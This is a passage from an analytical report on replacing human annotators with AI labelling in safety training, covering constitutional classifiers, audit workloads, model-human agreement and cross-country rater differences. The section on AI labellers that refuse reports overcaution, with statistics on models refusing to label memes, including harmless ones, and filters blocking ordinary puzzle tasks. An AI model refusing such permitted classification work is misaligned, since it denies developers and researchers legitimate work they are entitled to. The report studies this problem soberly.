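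OpenAI later trained its o-series reasoning models on the text of its safety policies, a method it calls deliberative alignment. It said it did this without people writing any of the reasoning or answers.

### Filters trained on invented examples

Developers can train filters on synthetic data in a similar way. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), another Anthropic paper, describes filters designed mainly to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Researchers listed what was allowed and what was forbidden. A model then wrote many requests and answers of both kinds, and other programs varied their wording and language. Anthropic used these examples to train one filter for users' messages and another for the chatbot's replies.

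The examples have to come from a model without the usual training to refuse, and even such a model sometimes declines or goes off topic. The paper recommends removing those failures because they can make the filter worse. Attack examples also need checking, and poor ones may do more harm than good. A better filter may therefore need a person or another model to confirm that answers that look dangerous really are.

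OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reads the policy each time it classifies something. A website that decides to allow erotic fiction, but not about real people, can therefore edit a paragraph of its policy instead of relabelling its examples and retraining, as it would with an ordinary filter. OpenAI recommends the model for new kinds of harm and for developers with too few examples to train a filter, but concedes that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

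### The case that AI labelling removes the limit

Developers have good reason to prefer AI labelling. The first drawback of human feedback that Anthropic listed in its 2023 post about Claude's constitution was that people may have to interact with disturbing outputs. Using a model to rank threatening messages spares annotators the distress of reading them.

AI labelling also lets developers change policies faster. Bai and colleagues wanted to avoid collecting new labels whenever they altered the objective. When OpenAI's annotators ranked answers to people who mentioned self-harm, they preferred ones that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not help users elsewhere. To correct this with human labels, the company would have had to rewrite the instructions and pay for the rankings again, whereas with rules it could change a sentence and rerun the model.

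AI labelling has a legal advantage because the files don't have to go to annotators abroad. If a developer in California asks a model on its own servers to rank two erotic stories, no vendor in Hyderabad transmits them and no annotator in Dhaka keeps a copy. The developer answers mainly to Californian and federal law, which allows most erotica. A Kenyan ruling that annotation is hazardous, or that clients employ their vendors' staff, would not affect this work.

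For legal adult material, this argument seems largely right. AI labelling can make a local ban ineffective if it is good enough for the developer to do without the annotators it has lost, even if some annotators are better. The argument fails for child sexual abuse images, which developers are generally not allowed to generate or hold. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool in November 2026, but the company still had to work within those limits, regardless of how much other work it had automated.

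### Where people remain

Bai and colleagues describe the list of principles as the only human oversight in their method. That is true of the harmlessness rankings, but people supplied much of the other data, and the method drew on earlier work by 324 American crowd workers. People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 requests designed to provoke harmful answers, mostly in Anthropic's earlier red teaming. The preference model was also trained on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

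A few researchers and lawyers at headquarters usually write the rules, and they can't draft a useful rule about violent threats without reading some. They also need seed examples, which are a small set of trusted labels used to show the model what the rule means or to adjust its instructions. OpenAI's researchers labelled 518 answers by hand for the company's rule-based rewards. At the fastest pace Sama's staff described, one person could do that in less than three days, so OpenAI had no need to send the work to Nairobi.

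Test sets are harder to shrink. To measure how often a filter misses threats, a developer needs examples with answers it trusts, and if the same model writes and grades them, the test will not reveal its blind spots. After release, people audit a sample of the model's decisions for the same purpose, and appeals add cases that users dispute. If the filter blocks a novelist's story as obscene, the novelist may want a person to read it, and that person will need to be somewhere it is legal to read and store the story.

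Red teaming has perhaps kept the most people. Companies use contracted experts, employees, volunteers, crowd workers and ordinary users, according to *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024). Anthropic trained its classifiers on synthetic data, but people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a general way past it. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the more efficient version that Anthropic described in January 2026. The attackers were mostly outsiders seeking a bounty rather than a vendor's employees working to a daily quota.

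Qian and colleagues found that crowd workers also do red teaming. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) points out that red teamers have to simulate harmful content as well as look at it, and that research on their mental health is limited. Writing explicit text is also legally riskier than receiving it, at least in India. If AI labelling replaces workers who do ranking but not those who do red teaming, the average legal risk for the remaining workers could rise.

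Finally, the model that does the labelling may have learned its judgement through several generations of training on human preferences, including those of the 40 InstructGPT contractors or their successors. If annotators in one country never ranked erotic answers, a model trained on their work may be unreliable on that subject, and using it to label new data would pass that weakness on to models trained on those labels. A developer would have to notice the problem before it could correct it with clear written rules.

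### What is left for people in a million items

An illustration with invented numbers helps to show how much work remains. A developer has a million passages that may contain violence or abuse. A model labels all of them, people audit 1%, and people also write labels for 5,000 seed examples. The human views come to

10,000 + 5,000 = 15,000.

The remaining 15,000 views are 98.5% fewer than if one person had labelled each passage. At Sama's stated pace of 70 passages per shift, they would take 214 shifts, about a year's work for one person. Labelling every passage once would take about 14,300 shifts, or 60 people for a year.

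Whether these are the hardest items depends on how the developer picks them. Suppose 2% of the passages, or 20,000, are severe enough to trouble most readers. Suppose also that half of the seed examples are severe, because the model most needs examples of that kind. A random audit of 10,000 passages would contain about 200 severe ones. But many developers would rather audit the items that the model labels with low confidence or that users complain about. If 30% of those were severe, an audit of the same size would contain 3,000 severe passages.

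| | People label everything | AI labels, random audit | AI labels, audit of doubtful items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human views | 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Severe passages viewed | 20,000 | 2,700 | 5,500 |
| Severe share of views | 2% | 18% | 37% |
| Severe passages per 70-item shift | 1.4 | 12.6 | 25.7 |

With the targeted audit, people see 98.5% fewer passages but only about 73% fewer severe ones. Each remaining shift contains 26 severe passages instead of one or two, because the model now labels the harmless passages that used to come between them. Managers can no longer protect an annotator by mixing harmless passages into her queue, and would have to give her shorter shifts or other work.

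This is still a large improvement overall. Nobody reads about 14,500 of the severe passages, and a developer could afford to look after one or two people properly. With random checks and few severe seeds, the remaining work might be hardly worse than the original work. The result depends heavily on the assumptions about severity, which developers have the data to replace with real figures.

AI labelling also weakens local law by making it much easier for developers to choose which country's law applies to the remaining human annotators. At the $112.50 per shift that OpenAI paid Sama, 214 shifts cost about $24,000. If a vendor in a more permissive country charged five times as much, moving those shifts there would add about $96,000, a trivial sum for a large developer. Moving all 14,300 shifts would add about $6.4 million, enough that a developer might question whether the labels were worth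 it.

### Does this hide the work?

Critics object that descriptions of the labelling process leave people out while people are still doing some of the work. *Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, argues that automation keeps creating new tasks for people at the edge of what machines can do, and that companies tend to hide those people. The book predates Constitutional AI, but auditing a model's doubtful labels is a good example of the work it describes.

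Wan and colleagues note that several companies reported to the index in 2024 that they used no human labour to create training data. Such a statement can be accurate and still hide annotators' work. Under the index's definitions, which Stanford CRFM reproduces, a developer that trains its model on a ready-made set of human preferences counts as having acquired a public dataset. It need not report that it had people create or annotate data, even if the preferences came from annotators in Nairobi. If the developer gets its labels from another company's model, it is one step further removed from the people who trained that model.

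A developer could reply that this argument would apply to nearly every product, since nearly all of them depend on somebody's past labour, and that a label an annotator wrote in 2021 doesn't expose her to anything new when a model learns from it in 2026. The point about exposure seems right, and a developer should reuse old labels if the aim is to reduce the number of people who read descriptions of abuse. But the reply doesn't answer the complaint about pay, since the annotator gets nothing for the reuse, or the complaint that outsiders can't tell how much new work there is.

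The critics' strongest point is about disclosure. Anthropic has published more than most developers about AI labelling, but it withholds so much about its human and synthetic data that outsiders cannot calculate what share of the work people still do. With so little disclosed, it is hard to refute either the claim that a given developer has removed the disturbing work or the claim that it has only moved it.

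Developers also have a commercial reason to stay silent, even if they have no wish to hide suffering. A recipe for synthetic data is valuable, and a list of vendors helps competitors. These are fair reasons to keep some details private, but a count of the items people viewed would reveal very little. A developer could publish that count for each new model, along with how many of the items were violent or sexual and which countries the viewers worked in.

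## Experiments on replacing annotators and on who does the labelling

Developers disclose too little for outsiders to tell how changing annotators affects a model. Researchers can study part of the question by giving the same material to different labellers. Some experiments compare people with a language model, and others compare people from different countries. Most of this research concerns hate speech and insults. Much less of it deals with explicit sexual material, so the evidence is weakest on the content that obscenity law covers.

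### How closely models match people

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) had a language model relabel 7,838 samples that people had already labelled for hate speech. The model's labels matched theirs on 86.4% of those samples and on 87.6% of 900 newer ones. Its errors were mostly false alarms. In the older set, it labelled 748 harmless samples hateful and 270 hateful samples harmless.

Agreement rates can be misleading when most of the material is harmless. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared seven models with crowd workers on news comments. In the sample that all seven labelled, the crowd called 7.5% of comments toxic, so a labeller that never flagged anything would agree with the crowd 92.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

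κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 0.31, even when Yue and Vance limited it to flagging as many comments as the crowd had. This is about 90% raw agreement, slightly less than the labeller that flags nothing achieved.

Yue and Vance also found that many of the errors occur because the models react to the word "you". Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Across 1.25 million comments, it flagged 12% of the harmless ones with no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowd worker flagged 6% and 10% of these groups, respectively. A filter trained on Haiku's labels might therefore block many heated but harmless replies. The bias did not appear in conversations between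 people and chatbots, so it may not affect preference data.

Under Haiku's labels, discussions became more toxic as replies got deeper, while under the crowd's labels they became slightly less toxic. A high kappa would not have ruled out this problem, because kappa doesn't show where the errors fall. In Yue and Vance's simulated audits, a thousand well-chosen human labels were enough to reject the trend found with Haiku's labels. This is encouraging for developers who want to keep only a small team of human auditors.

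Models also have trouble applying one rule at a time. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On OpenAI moderation examples covering sexual content, hate and violence, GPT-5.2 caught 97% of the unsafe items but judged only 76% of all items correctly, so it must have flagged many safe ones. When the rule concerned the author's intention instead of the wording, GPT-5.2 caught only a third of the violations in a set of news comments. Another model had labelled this second set, so some of the failures may be disagreements between models. GPT-5.2 is also no longer OpenAI's best model. But the pattern would matter for sexual content, where a crude joke and a sexual threat can use the same words.

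One clear advantage of models is their consistency. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that models labelling harmful posts about US elections agreed with one another more than human annotators did, and that a majority vote among several models outperformed any single model. But models trained on similar data may share the same mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of accuracy. All seven models that Yue and Vance tested over-flagged "you", so a vote among them would not have removed the bias.

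Few studies train a system with both human and model labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared the two for training a detector of anti-immigrant comments on TikTok. It reports systematic over-detection, with confident false alarms concentrated on comments that criticized immigration policy, and recommends that people review flagged comments on subjects where humans and models often disagree.

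### Languages and dialects

A labeller can do well in English and badly in other languages. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) had several models judge the same answers in several languages. The models agreed far more about violence than about a category of misuse, where the safety verdict depended heavily on the model. In that category, they nearly always agreed on whether an answer was a refusal, except in Telugu. Telugu is the main language of Hyderabad, so most people who could correct those labels live under Indian law.

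*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) reports a better result, though on an easier task. Dahir gave four small open models the same 100 harmful requests in both English and Somali, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort the 800 answers into refusals, compliance and unclear text. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, checked 74 answers and agreed with the model's label every time. Most of the bad Somali answers were gibberish or in the wrong language, which makes them easy to sort. Dahir expects more disagreement on borderline answers.

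Models can also influence human labels indirectly, by determining which comments annotators see. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in three Arabic dialects, used a small Llama model to screen 77,603 YouTube comments. The model flagged 18.6% of the Saudi comments, 16.3% of the Moroccan and 15.0% of the Egyptian. These rates may reflect real differences between the comments, so they don't measure the model's errors. The study then oversampled the flagged comments, which made up 42% of what annotators received, and hid the model's verdicts from them. Oversampling is a sensible way to find rare material, but if the model tends to miss a kind of Egyptian insult, Egyptian annotators will see less of it.

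### When the AI labeller refuses

Models sometimes refuse to label violent text, which an annotator in Nairobi may have no safe way to do. In an early test, *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (Selvanayagam and Kurti, 2025) asked the older OpenAI model whether memes were hateful, and it refused to process 144 of 487. The picture triggered half of the refusals and the text triggered the other half. Some of the refused memes were harmless, including one with a laughing Leonardo DiCaprio.

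When a model refuses to label an item, researchers can leave the item out, count it as harmful or send it to a person. Selvanayagam and Kurti say their main results exclude refusals, but their table of right and wrong answers adds up to all 487 memes, so some refusals seem to have been counted as labels.

Sonnet declined to label 12 of the 400 English answers and 22 of the 400 Somali ones, so Dahir labelled them by hand. They included three of the 30 Somali answers that went along with a harmful request, and none of the 21 English ones. These numbers are small, but leaving out the refused items would have removed a tenth of the Somali answers that mattered most.

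Newer models do not necessarily refuse less. *EnigmaForge* (2026) tests models on puzzles hidden in stories, which have nothing to do with labelling harmful content, yet filters blocked 585 of 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5.1. The model did very well on the 14 that got through. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did not have this problem, so the limit varied even between models from the same company.

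| Study | Task | Model | Refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selvanayagam and Kurti | Label memes as hateful or not | GPT-4o mini | 144 of 487 (30%) |
| Dahir | Sort answers to harmful requests | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34 of 800 (4%) |
| *EnigmaForge* | Solve puzzles | Claude Fable 5.1 | 585 of 600 (98%) |
| *EnigmaForge* | Solve puzzles | Claude Opus 5 | 176 of 600 (29%) |
| *EnigmaForge* | Solve puzzles | GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 600 |

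The supplier's own country may also matter. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), researchers sent batches of ordinary encyclopedia text to six AI providers. Two, both hosted in China, rejected the largest batches as sensitive or high-risk without identifying which passage triggered the rejection. Finding the triggers for one provider took 105 further requests, and its filter sometimes let the same text through. The paper doesn't establish why the filters block these passages. If Chinese content rules are the reason, they also limit what developers in other countries can label with these models.

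*UniSAFE* (2026) separates system-level refusals, where a filter blocks the request and returns an error, from model-level refusals, where the model replies that it won't help. A developer can sometimes avoid a model-level refusal by explaining that the task is labelling, but a system-level filter may block the request despite the explanation. Usage policies can also impose contractual limits. If a supplier's policy prohibits explicit material, a customer who sends it risks losing access, even if the model would have labelled it correctly.

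Unlike an obscenity statute, such a limit applies to the supplier's customers in every country, and the supplier can change it by releasing a new version of the model. A customer who gets an unexplained error message can do little but complain or leave, whereas a vendor charged under Kenyan law could argue in court that "obscene" is too vague.

Developers can switch away from a rented model fairly easily, however. None of the open models tested for *UniSAFE* showed any sign of a working safety filter, and a developer can run such a model on its own servers. Large developers can also use versions of their own models that haven't had the usual training to refuse. The new limit therefore mainly affects universities, small companies and others who rent models, and it restricts them less if a good open model handles their language.

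Efforts to make models safer could make them less useful as replacements for annotators. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts inside harmless tasks such as translation. For each text, Qwen3 produced harmful output in about four of the nine tasks on average, and Llama 3 in 0.2. Chu and colleagues treat this willingness as a fault, because a good human translator would stop. But a labeller that stops at every threat can't produce the data needed to train a filter against threats. Developers would need models that can distinguish a request to classify a threat from a request to polish it.

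Researchers also have good reasons to leave out the worst material, but doing so may make the results look better than they would be in practice. Chu and colleagues excluded sexual material about children. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos but excluded anything extremely graphic or explicit. This makes it hard to tell how well models label the videos that make annotators ill.

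### The same items for raters in different countries

To find out whether it matters who labels the data, researchers need people in several countries to rate the same items. Otherwise, Indian and American labels might differ only because the Indian annotators received worse material.

Two datasets from Google researchers established the approach. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 93 raters in India and 80 in the United States judge 990 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings, compared with the usual three to five. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive 4,554 English comments were. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment.

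The regions did not divide neatly into strict and permissive ones. Most raters in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found one comment about transgender athletes offensive, while most in South Asia, East Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe did not. People who live under a strict obscenity law do not necessarily give strict ratings.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed these two datasets and six others to see whether culture still mattered once other traits were known. They grouped countries into cultural zones using a worldwide survey of values. Their statistical model treats each rating as a sum:

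rating = baseline + age, gender and ethnicity + cultural zone + rater's own strictness + item's severity + noise.

Adding the cultural zone to the model improved its predictions in six of the eight datasets, but explained only about 4.6% of the remaining differences between raters on average. Culture therefore has a real effect, though most of the disagreement is between individuals.

A small average effect can still change the labels on particular items. Saakyan and colleagues looked for items that most people in exactly one group of countries would call unsafe. They scored each item by multiplying the probability of such a majority in one group by the probabilities that the other groups had none. For example, all five raters from more traditional countries objected to a comment about the Roman Catholic Church, while none of the eight from more secular ones did. With no prior assumption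 about either group, the probability of a majority against the comment is 1 − 0.5⁶, or 98.4%, in the first group and 0.5⁹, or 0.2%, in the second. The comment's score is therefore 0.984 × 0.998, or about 0.98.

At a cut-off of 0.5, roughly 10% of items were judged unsafe by only one group. At 0.7, the average fell to about 3%, so the size of the problem depends a good deal on how much certainty one requires.

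Other evidence suggests that background matters less. *Who and What?* (2026) found that no annotator trait predicted ratings in one dataset on offensiveness once the analysis accounted for each person's habits. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 24 predictors based on personal traits and their combinations explained about 7% of the variation in harm ratings.

Differences within a country can also be as large as those between countries. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes the DIVE dataset, in which raters scored AI-generated images from 0 (safe) to 4 (unsafe). The average score was 1.08 among women and 0.85 among men, and 1.2 among Black raters and 0.77 among White raters. All the raters lived in Britain or the United States, and in Saakyan and colleagues' analysis their cultural zone added nothing once age, gender and ethnicity were known.

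In the reanalysis, country of birth predicted safety ratings slightly better than country of residence in a dataset with good information on both. Obscenity law applies where a person is physically at work, but people seem to keep at least some of their judgments when they move. A developer that cannot get explicit answers ranked in Hyderabad could therefore get some of the same judgments by hiring people from Hyderabad who now live in San Francisco. They would be an imperfect substitute, since people who emigrate may differ from those who stay.

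Using a model to imitate the missing raters seems to work less well. Saakyan and colleagues trained two models, and prompted two others, to predict how each group of countries would judge an item. On the D3CODE comments, which had ratings from all four groups, none of the models did reliably better than labelling every comment unsafe. These were small models, and the best models of late 2026 might do better. The trained models were more useful for finding items the groups would probably disagree on, so that people could label those first.

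### Whose judgments go missing

DICES gives a rough idea of what a developer loses when one country's raters drop out. Saakyan and colleagues found 107 conversations that only the Indian raters would call unsafe, and 23 that only the Americans would. A developer without the Indian raters would therefore mark 11% of the 990 conversations as safe despite their objections, compared with 2% for a developer without the Americans. The conversations covered subjects like bias and misinformation as well as harmful content, so the loss on explicit material could be larger or smaller.

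When annotators opt out, the effect is similar to that of a ban but less visible. In an invented example, 100 annotators in a country with a strict obscenity law and 100 in a permissive one are asked to choose between an explicit answer and a milder one. If everyone answered, 80 in the strict country and 30 in the permissive one would choose the milder answer. But 70% of the first group and 10% of the second opt out.

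| | Strict country: chose milder answer | Permissive country: chose milder answer | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody answers | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 55% |
| 70% and 10% opt out at random | 24 of 30 | 27 of 90 | 42.5% |
| Same rates, but objectors in the strict country leave first | 10 of 30 | 27 of 90 | 31% |
| Law bars the strict country altogether | None | 27 of 90 | 30% |

The majority preference switches from the milder answer to the explicit one, although nobody has changed their mind. A reward model trained on the full set would score the milder answer about 0.2 higher than the explicit one. One trained on the second row would score it about 0.3 lower, so the chatbot would learn to favour the explicit answer for this pair.

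A developer can correct the second row by giving both countries equal weight. The average of 80% and 30% is 55%, the original answer. The same correction fails in the third row, where it gives only 32%, because the people who stayed in the strict country are unlike those who left. The correction is impossible after a ban, because the strict country has no annotators left.

The third row is probably closest to reality, since the people who find material most upsetting have the most reason to skip it. In *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026), participants in a 16-person workshop pointed out that queer annotators who label hate speech face concentrated hatred aimed at themselves. If they opt out more often, people whom homophobic abuse doesn't target will do most of the labelling of it. The workshop did not measure how often this happens.

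But people in labelling countries don't always avoid such work. In *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026) followed Tattle, an Indian organization that brought together 23 people to write 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing chatbot safety. The first subject was hate, and the group itself chose sex-related crimes as the second. Many contributors were social workers, journalists or activists who knew the subject well, and they worked in 90-minute discussions instead of full shifts. Working conditions may affect who opts out as much as national attitudes do.

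Davani and colleagues let raters say that they did not understand a comment. Raters did so in about 6% of responses from North America, Western Europe and Oceania, and in 2% from sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia. This pattern is unexpected because the comments were in English. Researchers often discard such answers, as Davani and colleagues did for the rest of their analysis, and so lose a larger share of responses from some regions than from others.

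The problem is worse when there are few annotators. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a newer safety test that covers several Asian countries, used 12 annotators in India, four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English. If one of them opted out, the test would lose a quarter of its judgments in that annotator's language.

Developers could at least record which labels are missing. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) asked volunteers to check safety labels in 11 languages and let them skip any item. It includes the skips in its percentages, so a reader can see how many judgments are missing. If vendors also counted skips and noted the country and subject of each, a developer would know when its labels on sexual content came almost entirely from one place.

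### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied the law that annotators work under and then measured the trained model. The TikTok study changed the labeller but not the law. The cross-country studies compare labels but do not train a chatbot on them. Existing data would do little to fill this gap. Saakyan and colleagues examined 1,062 candidate records and found only eight datasets that reported both where the raters came from and their basic demographic traits.

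A researcher can simulate how laws affect the data, even though no one can assign laws to countries at random. Annotators in four countries would rank the same 10,000 pairs of answers, including some about sex and violence that lawyers had cleared in all four. The researcher would then build several training sets from the rankings. One would be complete, another would leave out one country's rankings of the sexual answers, as if its law had barred them, and a third would fill that gap with a model's rankings. Every set would need the same number of rankings, or a worse result might only mean that the model trained on that set had less data.

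The researcher would then train several copies of one chatbot on each set, because two copies can differ by chance. People from all four countries would judge the copies' responses to new requests, noting when the chatbot wrongly refuses a medical question or helps write a threat. To reliably detect a rise in wrongful refusals from 10% to 12%, the researcher would need about 3,900 test requests for each version, or fewer if both versions answered the same ones.

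This would measure the effect of a gap in the labels, but not whether the law causes one. To test that, a researcher could offer the same lawful job to vendors in each country and record who accepts, at what price, and the reasons the others give for refusing. A researcher could also study a change in the law. If a Kenyan court limited exposure to violent material, for example, the researcher could compare labels from Nairobi before and after the ruling with labels from a country where the law had not changed.

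The labelling itself would cost only $25,000 if every pair were ranked once in each of the four countries, at 20 pairs an hour and the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama.
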